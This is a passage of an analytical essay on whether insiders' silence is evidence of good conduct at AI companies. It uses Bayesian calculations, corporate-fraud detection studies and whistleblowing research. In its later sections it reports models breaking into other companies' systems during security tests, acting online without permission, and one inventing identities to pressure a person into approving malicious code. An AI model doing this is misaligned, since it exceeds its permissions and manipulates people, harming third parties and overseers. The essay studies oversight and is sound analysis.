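In the original example, where p is 5%, a company with misconduct has a 79% chance of at least one allegation, compared with 10% for a well-run company. An allegation is therefore 7.9 times as likely if there is misconduct, and someone who thought misconduct was 50% likely should raise that to 89% after an allegation. If p is 0.5%, an allegation is 1.4 times as likely, and the same person should raise their estimate to 58%.

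These results depend heavily on how often well-run companies face allegations. If only 1% of them did, then even with p at 0.5%, an allegation would raise the probability of misconduct from 50% to 93%, while silence would raise the probability of good conduct from 50% to only 54%. Taking the allegations against OpenAI seriously is therefore consistent with giving its rivals little credit for having fewer.

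By contrast, the hiring explanation makes an allegation weaker evidence of misconduct. A company full of people ready to object might face an allegation half the time even if it were well run. With p at 5%, an allegation there would raise the probability of misconduct only from 50% to 61%.

OpenAI has had at least fourteen named accusers, but their allegations are not all independent. OpenAI dismissed three of these people in a single dispute, and several others spoke during the same few weeks of 2024. Suppose each allegation is twice as likely at a badly run company. Starting from even odds, fourteen independent allegations would raise the odds that OpenAI is badly run to 16,384 to 1 (2¹⁴). If the fourteen amount to only four independent pieces of evidence, the odds are 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. That is still high, but the factor of two and the count of four are both invented.

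Readers don't need this calculation for some of the allegations. OpenAI has confirmed that it closed its safety teams, for example, so anyone can judge that decision directly. The number of accusers matters more for claims that outsiders cannot check. Even proof that OpenAI did something wrong would not show that it behaved worse than a particular rival, because silence from the rival's insiders may barely change the probability of misconduct there.

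### How much corporate fraud goes undetected

Nobody has measured p at an AI company, but economists have estimated how often fraud at other companies comes to light. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) bases its estimate on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large listed US companies. After the scandal at its client Enron in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors searched those clients for similar fraud.

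The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. It counted only frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. If both groups committed fraud equally often, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at the Andersen clients, the share of fraud normally detected is the rate of exposed fraud at the other companies divided by the rate at the Andersen clients.

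The estimated share of frauds that came to light was 29% when measured by securities fraud that auditors detected, 34% by accounts that companies later had to correct, 47% by securities fraud in general and 52% by cases that led to action by the US securities regulator. Pooling the two measures best suited to the method gave 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%, which means that about two-thirds of frauds stayed hidden.

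Dyck and colleagues tested the main worry, that Andersen's clients were simply more dishonest, using eight measures of fraud or fraud risk for 1998 to 2000. Those clients were not significantly worse on any of them. The researchers also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny had faded, and found no significant difference between the groups. The true detection rate may be even lower than estimated, since the new auditors and reporters probably missed some fraud. However, the estimate for auditor-detected fraud rests on only 21 cases. Companies also settled the securities lawsuits out of court, so the frauds are alleged, without proof of intent.

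By the same study's estimate, about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. If a third of these frauds come to light, about 7% of companies with no known fraud are still committing it (0.067 ÷ 0.967). A clean record would then be about 1.5 times as likely at a company that isn't committing fraud as at one that is, which is enough to raise a 50% belief that a company is clean to 60%.

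That figure covers detection by anyone, including auditors and regulators. In Call and colleagues' sample, whistleblowers had exposed only about a tenth of the detected frauds. Multiplying the two fractions suggests that whistleblowers expose about 3% of all frauds, so their silence would be only 1.03 times as likely at a company without fraud as at a company with it. These are rough estimates because the two studies used different samples.

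The percentages may not apply to AI safety. Fraud is illegal, and auditors and lawyers earn money by looking for it, whereas a rushed safety test may break no law. The incentive to look seems to matter, since the estimated detection rate for securities fraud was only 29% at smaller companies, where lawyers have less to gain by suing. But reporters watch the five frontier developers closely, and many of their staff believe that lives depend on the work. Safety failures could be detected more or less often than fraud, but there is no good reason to assume that most become public.

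### Internal complaints and public ones

The absence of complaints can even be a bad sign. Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), the study mentioned earlier, linked more internal reports to fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. It used nearly two million reports from NAVEX Global, which runs reporting hotlines for companies.

The effects were modest. A company that used its system one standard deviation more actively (a typical amount of variation between companies) had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. These figures come from an earlier version of the research, which the two professors summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018).

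Their explanation is that all large companies have problems, and those that hear about them early can fix them. The study did not assign hotlines at random, so better management could explain both the reports and the smaller number of lawsuits. But the results count against the assumption that few complaints mean few problems. Many companies told the researchers that their goal was zero reports. Stubben and Welch (2018) remarked that this goal is easy to reach if employees don't know about the hotline or don't feel comfortable using it.

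The scarcity of public complaints about Google DeepMind or Anthropic would be reassuring if the company received many internal complaints and acted on them, but worrying if it received hardly any. The total number of internal complaints would not show which is true, because most hotline reports have little to do with a company's main risks. In Stubben and Welch's data, 55% concerned personnel matters such as harassment, and 0.7% concerned accounting. An AI company would have to publish its number of safety reports separately.

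Stubben and Welch cite research by Robert Bowen, Andrew Call and Shiva Rajgopal that linked external whistleblowing to more lawsuits and worse performance later. This supports treating the public allegations against OpenAI as a bad sign. The hotline research found no evidence that companies with more internal reports also had more external ones. That counts slightly against the idea that OpenAI's staff criticised it in public because they were used to arguing inside the company.

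However, old allegations may be a poor guide to present conduct. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing* (2017) found, using US government records of whistleblower cases, that accused companies misreported their finances less than comparable companies for at least two years afterward. If AI companies respond similarly, the 2024 accusations are better evidence about OpenAI's conduct at the time than about its conduct now. OpenAI abandoned its harshest exit terms after the scandal, but the evidence for wider improvement is weaker.

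### Whether insiders revealed the 2026 break-ins

In the summer of 2026, four of the five companies disclosed or confirmed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. These cases help to test silence as evidence of better conduct, because the failures are now known whether or not an insider reported them.

OpenAI was the first to disclose a break-in, in late July (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*). Its disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records, and Anthropic found three break-ins. Neither Anthropic nor the companies its models had hacked knew about them until that week, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. By Anthropic's account, no insider knew about them, so none could have spoken first. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January.

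Meta confirmed its case on August 5. It said Irregular, an outside company that tests models' hacking skills, had accidentally given one of Meta's models access to the internet. Irregular had also run the tests in which Anthropic's models escaped. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) adds that The Information, citing unnamed sources, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had altered the victim's internal systems. Those sources might have worked for Meta, Irregular or the hacked company. It is not clear whether they spoke before Meta did.

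The most revealing case is Google, whose Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May. Irregular says it notified all the affected AI developers in late July. The Wall Street Journal made the break-ins public on September 18, and Google then confirmed them, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Google had not disclosed the break-ins when Irregular notified it.

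People at Google knew about the failure for about seven weeks before the public did, while three of its rivals were publishing theirs. No named Google insider revealed it, though the Journal's anonymous source may have been an insider who spoke only after several weeks. Google said that it had made sure the three companies knew, and that Gemini stopped each time it identified its target as real. Some employees may have considered that an adequate response.

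As at the other companies, no named insider is known to have revealed OpenAI's break-in before the company did, so the company with the most public accusers did no better in this comparison. The comparison is limited because three of the four companies' incidents involved the same contractor, and the incidents were accidents rather than deliberate wrongdoing. It still shows that insiders' silence is poor evidence about failures that appear only in test records.

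The 2023 breach of OpenAI's messaging system is evidence of how likely employees are to reveal an incident they know about. Executives told staff, but the public did not find out until July 2024. If 300 employees knew, and each had an independent 5% chance of revealing it, the chance of them all staying quiet would have been about one in five million. If each had a 0.5% chance, it would have been 22%. Either each employee's chance of revealing this kind of incident was far below 5%, or something they had in common, such as the exit agreement, kept them quiet.

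Insiders sometimes disclose a problem before outsiders do, as Daniel Kokotajlo did in 2024 with Microsoft's early release of a version of GPT-4. Outside testers can also find a failure without a whistleblower. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute announced that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had acted without permission on the internet during its tests, and that one had invented online identities to press a person into approving malicious code. Ortutay quotes the institute as saying it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

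### Silence company by company

Silence from Anthropic's staff before 2026 is stronger evidence of better conduct than silence at the other companies. Anthropic employed many people who would have recognised a safety failure, including Jan Leike and William Saunders, who had already criticised OpenAI in public. It also began dropping its non-disparagement terms in June 2024. However, its staff held shares that were hard to sell, which gave them a financial reason to keep quiet, and they may also have done so out of loyalty. As a matter of judgement, the silence seems about twice as likely if Anthropic behaved better than OpenAI as if it did not, which would raise a 50% prior probability of better conduct to 67%.

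The ratio should be lower from February 2026, when Anthropic publicly dropped its promise to pause. No well-known insider accused the company over the change until Shaya Zarkesh published his letter in November 2026. If staff will not publicly attack a decision that outsiders have condemned, they may also stay quiet about decisions that outsiders cannot see. The independent safety ratings that put Anthropic first are better evidence in its favour than its staff's silence.

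**Google DeepMind** also had plenty of safety staff, and they could sell their shares freely. But Sofia Liguori's account of a lifelong ban on criticising Google, if accurate and typical, would give many of them the same reason to stay silent. Google removed its ban on AI weapons in early 2025, yet no well-known DeepMind insider publicly accused it of breaking its promises until July 2026. The weeks of silence over Gemini's break-ins are another reason to doubt that silence reflects good conduct. A ratio only slightly above 1 fits this record, and the ratings give little reason to think DeepMind behaved better than OpenAI.

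Meta insiders have sued the company and testified against it over products other than its frontier models, so fear does not silence everyone there. Their silence about the dangers of those models is still weak evidence of better conduct, because Meta is not known to have many people looking for those dangers. It has some staff with safety titles, but no reliable count exists, and employees who consider such risks far-fetched would have little reason to complain.

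Dozens of xAI workers have spoken anonymously, so the company is not a case of silence. The lack of well-known named accusers from its safety team does not show that xAI behaved better, because the team is tiny. If three people each had a 5% chance of speaking, there would be an 86% chance that none of them spoke, the same as for thirty people with a 0.5% chance each.

### What would make silence more informative

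Former employees of all five companies could state publicly that they are free to criticise, as *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* asked OpenAI's former employees to do. If most of a company's former safety staff said so and still made no allegations, a contract they had all signed could no longer explain their silence. One commenter objected that a private contract might in principle require a former employee to say this falsely, although a company would look terrible trying to enforce it.

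The former employee at METR favoured a more direct method, in which a company would mark certain public statements as open to challenge. Employees could anonymously add caveats or contradictions, which the company would have to display beside the statement. A promise to stop development at a certain level of capability would be a good candidate. If employees stayed silent, their silence would then be about a specific claim, and disagreeing would take much less courage than writing to a newspaper. The scheme would work only if employees trusted the anonymity and someone outside the company ran it.

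Independent reviewers could also question staff instead of waiting for them to come forward. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that outsiders check whether a company follows its own safety policy. Miles Brundage, one of OpenAI's fourteen named accusers, co-authored it. According to the paper, employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have not raised with senior management, though some may censor themselves.

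To continue the earlier example, suppose a reviewer interviews ten people who would know about any misconduct, and each would reveal it with probability 20%. All ten would conceal it only 11% of the time. If a well-run company passed 90% of such reviews, a clean result would raise the probability that a company is well run from 50% to 89%. Silence from thirty people who each had a 5% chance of going public would raise it less. The interviews would have to be confidential, or fear of the same managers could again keep everyone quiet at once.

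The public would also need to hear the result. In the most modest version that Homewood and colleagues describe, the company announces only that a review took place, which would leave outsiders no better able to judge it. A more ambitious version includes annual staff interviews and publishes the overall result. The most thorough version adds technical records, such as monitoring logs. Only a search of records could have found Anthropic's three break-ins, because no interviewee would have known about them.
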